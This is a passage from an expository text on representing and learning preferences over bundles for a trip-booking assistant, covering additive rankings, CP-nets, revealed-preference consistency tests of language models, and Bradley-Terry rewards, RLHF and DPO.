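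Della Lena and colleagues mainly study how people discover what they like. A consumer who always gets two items together can't tell which one made the experience good, and in their additive model, people learn most accurately by trying items one at a time. An assistant has the same problem when it tries to infer item values from past trips on which direct flights always came with refundable tickets. But single items can't show whether one item changes the value of another, so the assistant also needs to see some combinations.

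### Additive rankings and independence

A ranking of bundles is additive if the designer can give each item a number so that one bundle is at least as good as another exactly when its total is at least as high. *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures* (Slinko, 2007) also covers features with more than two versions, where each version of each feature gets a number.

Every additive ranking satisfies a condition called independence, which requires that adding the same new item to two bundles never changes their order. The new item adds the same amount to both totals, so the difference between them doesn't change. The traveller in the breakfast example violates independence, since adding the refundable ticket to both bundles reverses the preference.

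The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed the independence condition for ranking events by how likely they are. An event is a set of possible states of the world, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those states, so the mathematics is the same as for bundles. De Finetti conjectured that independence, together with completeness, transitivity and some minor requirements, guarantees that there are probabilities that match the ranking (van Eijck and Renne, 2014, *Belief as Willingness to Bet*).

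If the conjecture were true, a designer ranking bundles of desirable items could confirm that item values exist by checking independence, which involves only two comparisons at a time. This works for up to four items, but Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved in 1959 that it fails for five.

### The five-item counterexample

Christian and colleagues reproduce the 1959 ranking with new labels. Here the letters run in the opposite direction from before, with a as the least wanted item and e as the most wanted. Four of the comparisons in the ranking are:

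- d is better than {a, c};
- {b, c} is better than {a, d};
- {a, e} is better than {c, d};
- {a, c, d} is better than {b, e}.

If item values fitted this ranking, they would have to satisfy

d > a + c

b + c > a + d

a + e > c + d

a + c + d > b + e.

The left sides and the right sides both add up to 2a + b + 2c + 2d + e. Together, the four inequalities would make this total larger than itself, so no item values satisfy all four.

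The ranking still satisfies independence. To see why, suppose a, b, c, d and e have the values 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10, and all 32 bundles are ranked by their totals. The four comparisons are then ties, at 7, 9, 12 and 14 respectively. The only other ties come from adding the same items to both sides of one of these four.

We break the four ties as in the list, and the others in the same direction. No three bundles have the same total, so this can't create a cycle. Independence holds because the order of two bundles depends only on the items they don't share.

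Christian and colleagues point out that reversing the last comparison, between the two bundles in the middle of the ranking, makes the ranking additive. Item values of 20, 42, 50, 71 and 102 then fit all 32 bundles. A single answer from the traveller can therefore decide whether any item values fit the ranking, and checking independence would not reveal the problem.

In this example, using item values anyway would do little harm. An agent with the values 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 never gives a higher total to a bundle that the traveller likes less, but it sometimes treats two bundles as equal when the traveller prefers one. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, call such a ranking almost representable. With more items, some rankings satisfy independence but are not even almost representable, and Christian and colleagues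 show how to construct them.

Failures can also occur with only two features if each has three versions. Slinko gives an example from the mathematician Peter Fishburn, which translates into a traveller who ranks nine combinations of flight and hotel. Three of this traveller's preferences are:

| Preferred package | Rejected package |
|---|---|
| One stop, airport hotel | Two stops, suburban hotel |
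| Two stops, central hotel | Direct flight, airport hotel |
| Direct flight, suburban hotel | One stop, central hotel |

Each type of flight and each type of hotel appears once in each column, so no values for flights and hotels can make every preferred package score higher. Yet the full ranking looks orderly, because the traveller always prefers fewer stops for a given hotel, and always prefers a central hotel to a suburban one and a suburban hotel to an airport one for a given flight.

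### The cancellation condition

In 1964, the logician Dana Scott stated a cancellation condition that is strong enough. The condition applies to any list of comparisons, of any length and with repeats allowed, in which the first bundle in each comparison is at least as good as the second. If every item occurs as often among the first bundles as among the second bundles, then every comparison in the list must be a tie. A complete ranking of the bundles of finitely many items is additive if and only if it meets this condition.

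Independence and transitivity are both special cases. If a traveller prefers A to B but reverses the preference when x is added to both, the two preferred bundles together contain the same items as the two rejected ones, and neither comparison is a tie. In a cycle of three preferences, each bundle is preferred once and rejected once, so the items again match.

*On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko, 2011) describes the condition in terms of rearrangement. For a ranking without ties, the condition rules out any list of comparisons in which regrouping the items in all the rejected bundles would produce the preferred bundles. In the five-item example, a person who holds the four rejected bundles could swap each for a better one and end up with the same items in different groups.

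Scott's condition is sufficient because each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown item values. If a finite system of such inequalities has no solution, then by a standard theorem some of them, each counted a whole number of times, add up to a contradiction. The condition rules out every such contradiction.

Checking every possible list by hand is impractical. Conder and Slinko count how many different comparisons are needed to show a contradiction when the ranking has no ties and satisfies independence. Four are always enough for five items, and five for six items. With seven items, some rankings have contradictions that appear only in lists of at least seven different comparisons. The number needed is always at most one more than the number of items, but no fixed, finite list of conditions works for every number of items.

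A designer can avoid this search by using linear programming, which the test for Markov rewards also uses. The unknowns are now the item values, and each stated preference requires the preferred bundle to be worth more than the other by at least the margin ε. This method also works when the traveller has compared only some of the bundles.

Any numbers in the right order will fit a ranking of single items, so a designer who has only that ranking cannot test whether the traveller's preferences are additive. If the designer treats them as additive, that is an assumption, and only comparisons between bundles can show that it is wrong.

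### Sets from which only one item will come

The traveller has so far received everything in the bundle. But an assistant may also have to compare sets of alternatives, such as two hotels it could hold until tomorrow or several flights among which the airline will choose. Barberà and colleagues show how much depends on what the set means. If x is better than y, there are six ways in which someone might reasonably rank {x}, {y} and {x, y}:

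| What the set means | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| The person gets both and wants both | {x, y}, {x}, {y} |
| The person gets both and wants neither | {x}, {y}, {x, y} |
| Chance picks one | {x}, {x, y}, {y} |
| Chance picks one, and the person considers only the worst case | {x}, then {x, y} and {y} tied |
| The person picks one and cares only about the result | {x} and {x, y} tied, then {y} |
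| The ranking measures only freedom of choice | {x, y}, then {x} and {y} tied |

A person who will choose later may also prefer {x, y} to {x} because x may sell out or their plans may change. An assistant that holds two hotel rooms for a traveller should treat the second as a useful backup if holding it is free. But if the booking site will assign one of the two rooms, including the worse room makes the offer less attractive.

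### The Kannai-Peleg theorem

When one item will be selected from a set by chance, with unknown probabilities, two conditions seem reasonable. The first is the Gärdenfors principle, sometimes called dominance. Adding an item that is better than everything in a set makes the set better, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set worse. The second is a weak form of independence. If one set is better than another, adding the same new item to both may produce a tie but must not reverse their order.

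In 1984, Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that with six or more items, no complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty sets satisfies both conditions. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2014) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose an airline will assign the traveller one flight from a set, and the possible flights are numbered from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

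The first step is to show that only the best and worst flights in a set can matter. By the Gärdenfors principle, {2, 3} is better than {3}, so adding flight 1 to both makes {1, 2, 3} at least as good as {1, 3}. The principle also makes {1} better than {1, 2}, so adding flight 3 to both makes {1, 3} at least as good as {1, 2, 3}. Therefore {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} must tie. The same reasoning works for larger sets, so adding or removing flights between the best and worst doesn't change a set's place in the ranking.

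Next, suppose that {3} were better than {2, 5}. Adding flight 6 to both would make {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. Filling in the middle flights would then make {3, 4, 5, 6} at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. But the second set is the first with a better flight, flight 2, added, so it must be strictly better. This is a contradiction, so {2, 5} must be at least as good as {3}.

{3} is better than {3, 4}, which is better than {4}, so {2, 5} is better than {4}. Adding flight 1 to both sets makes {1, 2, 5} at least as good as {1, 4}. Filling in the middle again makes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. But the first set is the second with a worse flight, flight 5, added, so it must be strictly worse. The two conditions therefore contradict each other.

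The theorem doesn't apply to travel packages, or to cases where the traveller will choose the flight, because the Gärdenfors principle is the wrong requirement for both. A traveller who receives the whole bundle is glad to get breakfast even if it is the least valuable upgrade, and a traveller who can choose among flights isn't harmed by an unattractive extra option.

If the airline will choose, the designer has to give up one of the conditions or leave some sets unranked. Judging each set by its worst flight violates the Gärdenfors principle, because {1, 2} then ties with {2}. Treating the flights in a set as equally likely and averaging their values violates independence. For example, a single flight worth 6 is better than a set of three worth 9, 4 and 2, which averages 5. Adding a flight worth 0 to both lowers the averages to 3 and 3.75, which reverses the order. The reversal makes sense,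 because the traveller has a one-in-two chance of getting the worthless flight from the first set but only one in four from the second. A designer who can find out the probabilities therefore has little reason to insist on independence in this form.

*Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021), which shares its main title with the earlier survey by Barberà and colleagues, proves that the two conditions become compatible if the designer does not rank the set that contains only the two worst items. The proof above relies on this set, {5, 6}, to show that {2, 5, 6} ties with {2, 6}. Omitting a set that contains both the best and the worst item would not help, because the proof never uses one. If independence must keep every strict preference strict, the conflict remains even when the ranking can be incomplete.

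Other plausible rules for ranking sets can also conflict in ways that are hard to spot. Geist and Endriss took 20 conditions from the literature and had a computer check about a million combinations of them for sets of up to eight items. The search found 84 impossibility theorems, each of which needs all of its conditions. One of them shows a conflict among four conditions that economists had earlier published as consistent.

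## Writing down and eliciting a ranking of bundles

With ten two-way features, the trip-booking assistant chooses among 1,024 packages, which form 1,024 × 1,023 ÷ 2 = 523,776 pairs. The traveller doesn't have to compare every pair, because many answers follow from earlier ones by transitivity. But the packages have 1,024! (1,024 × 1,023 × … × 1) possible rankings without ties, and no yes/no question is certain to rule out more than half of the rankings that remain. Finding the traveller's ranking can therefore take log₂(1,024!) answers, or about 8,770, even if the designer always picks the best possible question. At five seconds each, the slower end of what Christiano and colleagues measured for video clips, that would take more than twelve hours.

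An assistant that needs only the best package can run a knockout tournament. This takes 1,023 comparisons, because each one eliminates a single package. That is still far too many for one trip, so it helps if the traveller can state general rules instead of comparing packages.

### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a collection of such rules. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) define it as a graph with a table for each feature. An arrow from one feature (the parent) to another means that the preferred version of the second may depend on the version of the first. Each feature's table ranks its versions separately for each combination of its parents' versions.

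Each line of a preference table applies only when everything else is equal. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He was comparing round tables with square ones of similar height, wood and price, not with every square table.

Suppose the traveller always prefers a direct flight to one with a stop, and a refundable ticket to a non-refundable one. The direct flight lands in the afternoon, so with that flight they prefer a central hotel. The other flight lands near midnight, so with that one they would rather sleep at the airport. The CP-net has a single arrow, from flight to hotel, and four lines in its tables:

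| Feature | When the line applies | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Always | Direct over one stop |
| Ticket | Always | Refundable over non-refundable |
| Hotel | The flight is direct | Central over airport |
| Hotel | The flight has one stop | Airport over central |

If there are ten two-way features, each with at most two parents, and the arrows form no loops, the traveller fills in at most 35 lines. But each extra two-way parent doubles the length of a feature's table, so a feature that depended on all nine others would need a table of 512 lines.

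Features with many possible values, such as price, also make tables long. Yaman and desJardins (2012), in *More-or-Less CP-Networks*, describe an online auctioneer who wants payment by cheque up to $50 and by credit card above that. If the price can take 1,000 values, an ordinary table needs 1,000 lines to express this preference. Their version needs only two lines, one for each price range.

To find the best package, the assistant goes through the features in order, parents before children, and gives each feature its preferred version. Here it picks a direct flight and a refundable ticket, and then a central hotel because the flight is direct. If the direct flights are sold out, it starts with a one-stop flight and picks a refundable ticket and the airport hotel. This takes one step per feature, so ten features need ten steps instead of 1,023 comparisons.

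Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that uses the same method to display a six-part medical record according to a doctor's preferences. It starts by hiding the CT scan and showing a processed version of the X-ray. If a reader zooms in on part of the CT scan, the program keeps that choice fixed, goes through the other parts again, and shows the plain X-ray instead.

The method doesn't work for every kind of restriction. A budget may cover any two of a direct flight, a refundable ticket and a central hotel, but not all three. No single feature is then fixed in advance, so the assistant has to compare the remaining packages.

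### Comparing packages by improving flips

An improving flip changes one feature of a package to a version that the traveller prefers, given the rest of the package. If a series of improving flips leads from one package to another, the second is better. Boutilier and colleagues prove that for a CP-net without loops or ties, this method finds every comparison that follows from the tables. When no series connects two packages in either direction, a complete ranking that fits the tables can put either one higher.

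Consider these two packages:

- direct flight, central hotel, non-refundable ticket;
- one stop, airport hotel, refundable ticket.

The only improving flip from the direct-flight package is to make the ticket refundable, which gives the best package. The only improving flip from the one-stop package is to make the flight direct. Changing the hotel from airport to central then gives the best package again. Neither series of flips passes through the other package, so the tables do not rank the two. The traveller never said whether a direct flight matters more than a refund.

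The tables rank 22 of the 28 pairs and leave six open. If the traveller always preferred a central hotel, there would be no arrow, and the tables would rank only 19 pairs. The arrow adds rankings because a CP-net gives a parent priority over the features that depend on it. A direct flight with the airport hotel is better than a one-stop flight with the same hotel, by a single flip, so the traveller would rather have the wrong hotel for a direct flight than the right hotel for a one-stop flight. A designer should check that the traveller means this, because someone describing their taste in hotels may not realise that they are also giving the flight priority over the hotel.

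Finding the best package is much easier than comparing two arbitrary ones. The last row of the table comes from *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014), and the other rows come from Boutilier and colleagues. The results for comparing two packages apply when each feature has two versions.

| Task | Arrows in the CP-net | Computation needed |
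|---|---|---|
| Find the best package | No loops | Proportional to the number of features |
| Sort a list of packages into an order that fits the tables | No loops | At most proportional to the number of features times the square of the list's length |
| Decide whether one package must be better than another | No loops, at most one parent per feature | At most proportional to the square of the number of features |
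| Decide whether one package must be better than another | At most one route along the arrows between any two features | NP-complete |
| Decide whether one package must be better than another | Any, including loops | PSPACE-complete |

NP-complete problems have no known efficient general solution, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder. An assistant that only shows the traveller a list of packages can avoid the hard problem, because it can use any order that fits the tables. But if it books the top package without asking, it may be relying on a comparison the traveller never made.

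Comparing two packages is difficult because some improving flips lead to dead ends. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, someone prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers. They want a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, and a white shirt if they don't. To show that a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt are better than a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, a program can look for improving flips that lead from the second outfit to the first. If it starts by changing the trousers to black, which is an improvement, it can never change them back to white, so it can't reach the first outfit. If it changes the jacket and then the shirt, it gets there in two flips. With more features, a program may have to try a great many orders of flips.

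### Preferences that CP-nets handle badly

The preferences of the traveller who wants the same airline both ways, but doesn't mind which, require a loop, with an arrow in each direction between the outbound and return airlines. Suppose the designer draws only the arrow from the outbound airline to the return airline, and records the traveller as indifferent about the outbound one. Flying with airline 1 both ways is then better than going out with 1 and back with 2. That mixed trip ties with airline 2 both ways, because only the outbound airline differs. Airline 2 both ways is better than going out with 2 and back with 1, which ties with airline 1 both ways for the same reason. Airline 1 both ways would then have to be better than itself, which is impossible.

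The designer can fix this by drawing arrows in both directions, so that the traveller prefers each flight to be on the same airline as the other. The tables then rank both matching trips above both mixed trips. Goldsmith and colleagues give the same pattern for a diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and point out that no CP-net without loops produces these preferences.

Loops can also make the rules contradictory. If the return airline should match the outbound one, but the outbound airline should differ from the return one, the improving flips go round in a circle. Boutilier and colleagues prove that this can't happen without loops, provided the tables contain no ties. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking an arbitrary CP-net for such circles is PSPACE-complete. A designer can avoid the loop by treating the two airlines as one feature with four versions, but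 this makes the tables longer.

CP-nets also leave out most information about complements. A traveller who always wants a refundable ticket and always wants free hotel cancellation will fill in the same tables whether or not the two are worth more together. The tables record a dependence between two features only when one changes which version of the other the traveller prefers.

### Asking about whole bundles

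Direct questions about bundles can supply what the tables leave out, but people tire of answering them. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested having a language model answer on a person's behalf. They studied the assignment of university courses, where some courses are complements and others are substitutes.

Schools including Wharton and Columbia Business School use Course Match, a system in which students give each course a value and can add adjustments for pairs of courses. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students rarely used the adjustments and sometimes made mistakes. A later system also asks students to compare whole schedules and trains a neural network to predict how much each student would value any schedule.

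Soumalias and colleagues replaced the student's answers with those of a language model. The student describes their preferences once in ordinary language, for example that they want morning laboratory sessions or two courses that complement each other. The language model uses this description to answer about 300 comparisons between schedules. The system trains the neural network on these answers and gives the student the available schedule with the highest predicted value.

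The study used simulated students, with mistakes modelled on those in the laboratory experiment. One copy of Llama 3.1, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, turned each student's numerical values into a description without numbers, and another copy answered the comparisons. The researchers gave every course unlimited places to isolate the effect of learning preferences more accurately.

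On average, the students' schedules were worth 19.3 per cent more than the ones they would have received from their original reports alone. The new schedule was better in 74 per cent of cases and worse in 26 per cent. In the same simulation, the earlier system raised the average value by 14.2 per cent when students answered 20 comparisons themselves.

The language model gave the right answer only about 72 per cent of the time, so the researchers had to limit the effect of its mistakes. They made it go through the courses, complements and substitutes in each schedule before choosing. Without these steps, its accuracy fell to about 60 per cent and the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

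The researchers also trained the neural network with a formula that limits the penalty for confidently disagreeing with an answer. The usual formula makes this penalty very large, so a few wrong answers can greatly distort what the network learns. With the usual formula, the gain was only 8.3 per cent.

The choice of questions mattered about as much. The system repeatedly drew two plausible versions of the student's preferences and asked about the best schedule under each, which concentrated the questions on schedules the student might receive. Choosing questions at random gave a gain of 9.9 per cent. The final predictions still matched the student's full ranking poorly, with a rank correlation that rose only from 0.27 to 0.39. An assistant can therefore find a much better bundle without learning the whole ranking.

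The researchers tested how much inaccuracy the system could tolerate by replacing the language model with one that made random mistakes at a fixed rate. The average value rose by 26.5 per cent when 70 per cent of the answers were right and by 4.3 per cent when 60 per cent were right. It fell by 14.2 per cent when 55 per cent were right. Soumalias and colleagues prove that the student's true values give the lowest training loss whenever accuracy is above 50 per cent, but this doesn't guarantee a better schedule from a limited number of answers. The real language model was slightly more accurate than the 70 per cent version but produced a smaller gain, so its mistakes may have been more systematic.

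Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tried a similar approach in auctions where people bid on bundles. Their best design reached approximately efficient outcomes with a fifth as many questions as a traditional method. A traveller using the trip-booking assistant might write that they would give up a refund for a direct flight unless the trip is for work. This ranks the pair that the CP-net left unranked, although the language model could still misread less explicit remarks.

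### Choices under a budget

The assistant can also learn from what the traveller has already bought. If the traveller bought bundle x when they could have afforded bundle y, economists say that they revealed a preference for x over y. If they also bought y when they could have afforded z, they indirectly revealed a preference for x over z.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is a consistency condition on such choices. If someone has revealed a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain of choices, then x must not have been cheaper than y when they chose y.

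Suppose a traveller spends $1,000 per trip on hotel nights and guided tours. On the first trip, a night costs $100 and a tour costs $200, and they buy two nights and four tours. On the second, a night costs $200 and a tour costs $100, and they buy four nights and two tours.

| Prices | Two nights and four tours | Four nights and two tours |
|---|---|---|
| Night $100, tour $200 | **$1,000 (chosen)** | $800 |
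| Night $200, tour $100 | $800 | **$1,000 (chosen)** |

Each time, the bundle the traveller didn't choose was $200 cheaper, so they could have bought it and had money left for more nights or tours. The first choice therefore reveals that two nights and four tours are strictly better, and the second reveals the opposite. The choices violate GARP, and no fixed ranking in which more is always better can explain them. The traveller's tastes may have changed between the trips, but applying GARP means assuming that they didn't.

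The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function under which every purchase is the best choice within its budget. If such a function exists, there is one that is continuous, concave and increasing in the quantity of each good. Concavity roughly means that extra amounts never become more valuable as the person gets more.

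To check this, a program looks for a utility u and a positive number λ for each choice. The number λ represents the value of an extra dollar. For every two choices s and t, they must satisfy

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s − cost of bundle t, both at the prices for choice t).

The two trips would require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −200λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −200λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −200(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. When the inequalities do have a solution, they usually have many. Choices that satisfy GARP may be compatible with many rankings of the bundles the traveller never bought.

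Few people satisfy GARP over a long series of choices. *GARP-EFM* (2026) analyses 154 people who each made 50 choices under different prices. Only 20 of them (13 per cent) satisfied it. Economists therefore often use Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1. It is the largest fraction e at which the violations disappear when another bundle counts as affordable only if it cost no more than e times what the person spent.

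The traveller above has a CCEI of 0.8, because each rejected bundle cost 80 per cent of the chosen one. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets the remaining 0.2 as the largest share of the budget that a person may have wasted through inconsistent choices, so the traveller may have wasted up to $200. The people in *GARP-EFM* had an average CCEI of 0.870.

### Testing language models for consistency

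Researchers have given language models the same tests. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, repeatedly divide 100 points between two goods at different prices. They used four pairs of goods: two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. They ran a test of 25 choices 100 times for each pair, and also tested 347 people.

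GPT-3.5's average CCEI was above 0.997 for all four pairs, higher than the human average. But its consistency fell significantly when the researchers stated each price as the number of points per unit instead of the number of units per point. The budgets were the same, so this shouldn't have affected the choices. Consistency also fell when the model had to pick from 11 listed options instead of naming its own amounts.

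Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and sharing tests with four later models. The table gives average CCEI scores alongside the range of averages from human studies.

| Decision-maker | Two risky accounts | Sharing with another person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
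| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

Simulated agents that chose at random scored significantly lower than all four models, so an easy test does not fully explain the high scores. The two smaller models, Qwen and Llama, became less consistent when they had to make all 25 choices in one reply or choose from a list. The two larger models stayed consistent under both changes.

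More recent work also finds that language models are sensitive to how a question is worded or presented. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models are coherent about the economic content of a choice, but that economically irrelevant features still affect what they choose. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) extends GARP and the CCEI to moral questions by giving models the same survey several times with different sets of permitted answers. Rawat treats such results as diagnostics that depend on the prompt, the model and the subject, not as evidence that a model has a stable utility function.

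In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using these tests to train language models as well as to evaluate them. A developer would generate budget problems automatically, have the model solve them, and penalise it by 1 − CCEI. This needs no human labels, because the developer checks the model's answers only against one another. GARP is necessary and sufficient for a set of choices to maximise some utility function, so a model whose answers satisfy it would pass any other test of whether those answers do so.

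The CCEI can equal 1 even though the choices violate GARP, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that a developer can avoid this problem by drawing the prices at random from a continuous range, provided the model spends its whole budget and makes each choice independently.

There is some evidence that this kind of training signal is useful. *GARP-EFM* trained a forecasting model on artificial shoppers whose choices satisfy GARP, which improved its predictions of what real people would buy. But this tested prediction, so it doesn't show how a language model would behave after training with Andrews's penalty.

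### How much a consistent set of choices proves

Andrews suggests that the tests may be more demanding in richer settings than the two-good problems researchers have mostly used. But adding goods alone makes the tests less demanding. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) calculate the share of all possible ways to spend the budgets that would satisfy GARP. A higher share means a weaker test. In an example with two budgets, the share is 0.82 with two goods and about 0.95 with three.

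Crawford and Tian prove that, under mild conditions on prices, the share approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows and the number of choices stays fixed. A violation requires a cycle of choices in which each chosen bundle was affordable when the person chose the one before it. At least one bundle in the cycle must have been affordable only because it was concentrated on goods that were relatively cheap at the time of the previous choice. When there are many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread the money thinly, so very few are concentrated in this way.

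The effect is large with realistic prices. Crawford and Tian ran simulations based on grocery purchases by 2,100 households in the Denver area. With ten choices, more than 95 per cent of all possible spending patterns satisfied GARP once there were 11 goods, and 99.96 per cent did with 24 goods. Asking for 50 choices instead of ten helped, but the share still reached 95 per cent at 20 goods.

A designer can make the test stricter by choosing the prices carefully. With 25 choices among 20 goods, one standard experimental design brought the share down to 0.60. The designer can also assume that preferences within one group of goods don't depend on goods in other groups. Dividing 24 goods into six groups of four and requiring consistency both within the groups and overall brought the share down to at most 0.07. But if hotels and flights were in different groups, a traveller whose preferred hotel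 depends on the flight would fail such a test, even with perfectly consistent preferences.

Even a demanding consistency test can't show that an assistant has the right preferences. An assistant that always spent the whole budget on hotel nights would satisfy GARP at any prices, because it would be maximising the number of nights, but it would be useless to a traveller who wanted tours. Wang and colleagues found that giving language models different personas, such as particular occupations, changed their preferences in economic games but not their consistency in the budget tests.

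Andrews stresses that a model can be coherent and still have terrible goals. One study Andrews cites, *Utility Engineering* (2025), asks language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, swaps the order of the options and combines the answers. By Andrews's account, the larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals.

To find out whether an assistant has the right preferences, a designer has to compare its choices with the traveller's. The traveller's choices may be inconsistent too. An assistant that exactly reproduced the choices of any of the 134 people in *GARP-EFM* who violated GARP would also violate it.

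## Turning comparisons into a numerical reward

Most of the people in the budget experiments contradicted themselves at some point, and a traveller asked the same question on two different days may too. The usual way of turning comparisons into rewards treats every answer as partly random and uses how consistently a person expresses a preference to infer how strong it is.

### The Bradley-Terry model

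The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard formula in 1952. It turns the gap between two options' scores into the chance that a person picks one over the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's.

Solving for the gap gives ln(P / (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

| How often the person picks A | Odds | Gap |
|---|---|---|
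| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.9 |

A designer starts with the answers and works back to the scores. Suppose a traveller compares packages A and B on 100 occasions and picks A 73 times. If the chance of picking A is P each time, the probability of these answers is

P^73 × (1 − P)^27.

The likelihood is the probability of the recorded answers, given the scores. It is largest when P is 0.73, so the best estimate of the gap between the two scores is about 1. With many options, a program looks for the scores that maximise the product of the probabilities of all the recorded answers. In practice it minimises the sum of −ln P(chosen over rejected), which gives the same scores.

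The scores also predict answers to new questions. If the traveller picks A over B and B over C 73 per cent of the time each, both score gaps are 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so the model predicts that the traveller will pick A over C 88 per cent of the time. If they do so only 60 per cent of the time, no scores fit all three rates. If the answers form a cycle, with the traveller picking A over B, B over C and C over A 73 per cent of the time each, the fitted scores are all equal, and the model predicts a 50 per cent rate for every pair.

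Christiano and colleagues brought this method to deep learning in 2017. They trained a neural network to compute the scores, so it could also score video clips that nobody had compared.

### Where the size of a gap comes from

If the traveller compares A and B only once and picks A, the likelihood is P. It is 0.73 for a gap of 1 and 0.993 for a gap of 5. The choice shows which package is better, but the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so there is no best estimate of the gap.

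Programs avoid infinite scores by penalising large ones. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) describes a standard version that adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to the quantity being minimised. The designer's choice of λ then determines the size of the gap the traveller's single answer produces, which is about 2.1 when λ is 0.1 and about 3.9 when λ is 0.01.

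This matters because large training sets rarely repeat a question. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that strength of preference is hard to infer reliably from choices alone when people see each comparison only once. The network then has to generalise from similar comparisons. If people choose direct flights in 90 per cent of many different comparisons with one-stop flights, the network can treat these comparisons roughly as repetitions of one question.

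Even when each comparison is repeated many times, the reward gaps depend on the assumed shape of the noise. The Bradley-Terry formula makes the gap for a 99 per cent choice rate 4.6 times as large as the gap for a 73 per cent rate. The probit model, a common alternative that assumes the noise follows a bell curve, gives a ratio of 3.8. Both models can fit the choice rate for any single pair perfectly, so a designer needs data from several overlapping pairs to distinguish between them.

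A more basic problem is that how reliably people choose one option over another can differ from how strongly they prefer it. A traveller offered the same seat for $200 or $201 will almost always take the cheaper one, although they hardly care about a dollar. The formula turns this into an enormous difference in reward. The same traveller may hesitate between a week in the mountains and a week at the beach because the two are hard to compare, and the formula turns this into a small difference in reward.

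### Training a policy on the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train a policy. Rawat describes the usual three stages for a language model. Developers first train the model to imitate good example answers, which produces a reference model. They then have people compare pairs of its answers and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the average reward of the model's answers, minus λ (not the λ in the penalty on scores) times a measure of how far its answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. Without this second term, the model tends to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates.

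The best policy for this objective has a simple form. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

reference probability × e^(reward / λ).

Suppose the reference assistant recommends package A or package B with equal probability, and A's reward is 1 higher. With λ at 1, the trained assistant recommends A 73 per cent of the time, as often as the traveller would pick it. With λ at 0.5, it recommends A 88 per cent of the time, and with λ at 0.2, 99.3 per cent.

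Doubling the reward gap has the same effect as halving λ. An assistant that books the top package on a list can ignore the size of the gaps, but the behavior of a policy trained this way depends on it. If the gaps are too large for one kind of request and too small for another, the policy will move too far from the reference model on the first and not far enough on the second.

### Skipping the reward model

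Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, obtains the policy without fitting a separate reward model. It starts by solving the formula above for the reward:

reward = λ × ln(new probability / reference probability) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to a given request. It is hard to calculate, because it depends on all possible answers. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two rewards, so the constant cancels. The gap becomes

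λ × ln(new / reference, for the chosen answer) − λ × ln(new / reference, for the rejected answer).

A developer can put this gap directly into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and adjust the language model to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. This is supervised training on a fixed set of comparisons, with no reinforcement learning loop.

The two routes give the same result for the assistant above. With λ at 0.5, its probabilities moved from 50–50 to 88–12. The formula gives 0.5 × ln(0.88 / 0.12), which is about 1, the gap we started with.

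The comparisons still don't determine the level of the rewards. In Rawat's example, keeping an engine is worth 1 and replacing it is worth −0.5, but the rewards implied by the trained policy are 0.24 and −1.26. The gap is still 1.5, but both rewards are 0.76 lower, and the shift is different for an engine with high mileage. Because the shift can vary with the situation, we can't use such rewards to compare good answers to different requests.

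DPO still has the problem of one-sided data. If people always chose the same answer, the likelihood keeps rising as the model makes the rejected answer less and less probable. Rawat mentions a variant, IPO, that changes the formula to reduce this overfitting.

### Ranked lists

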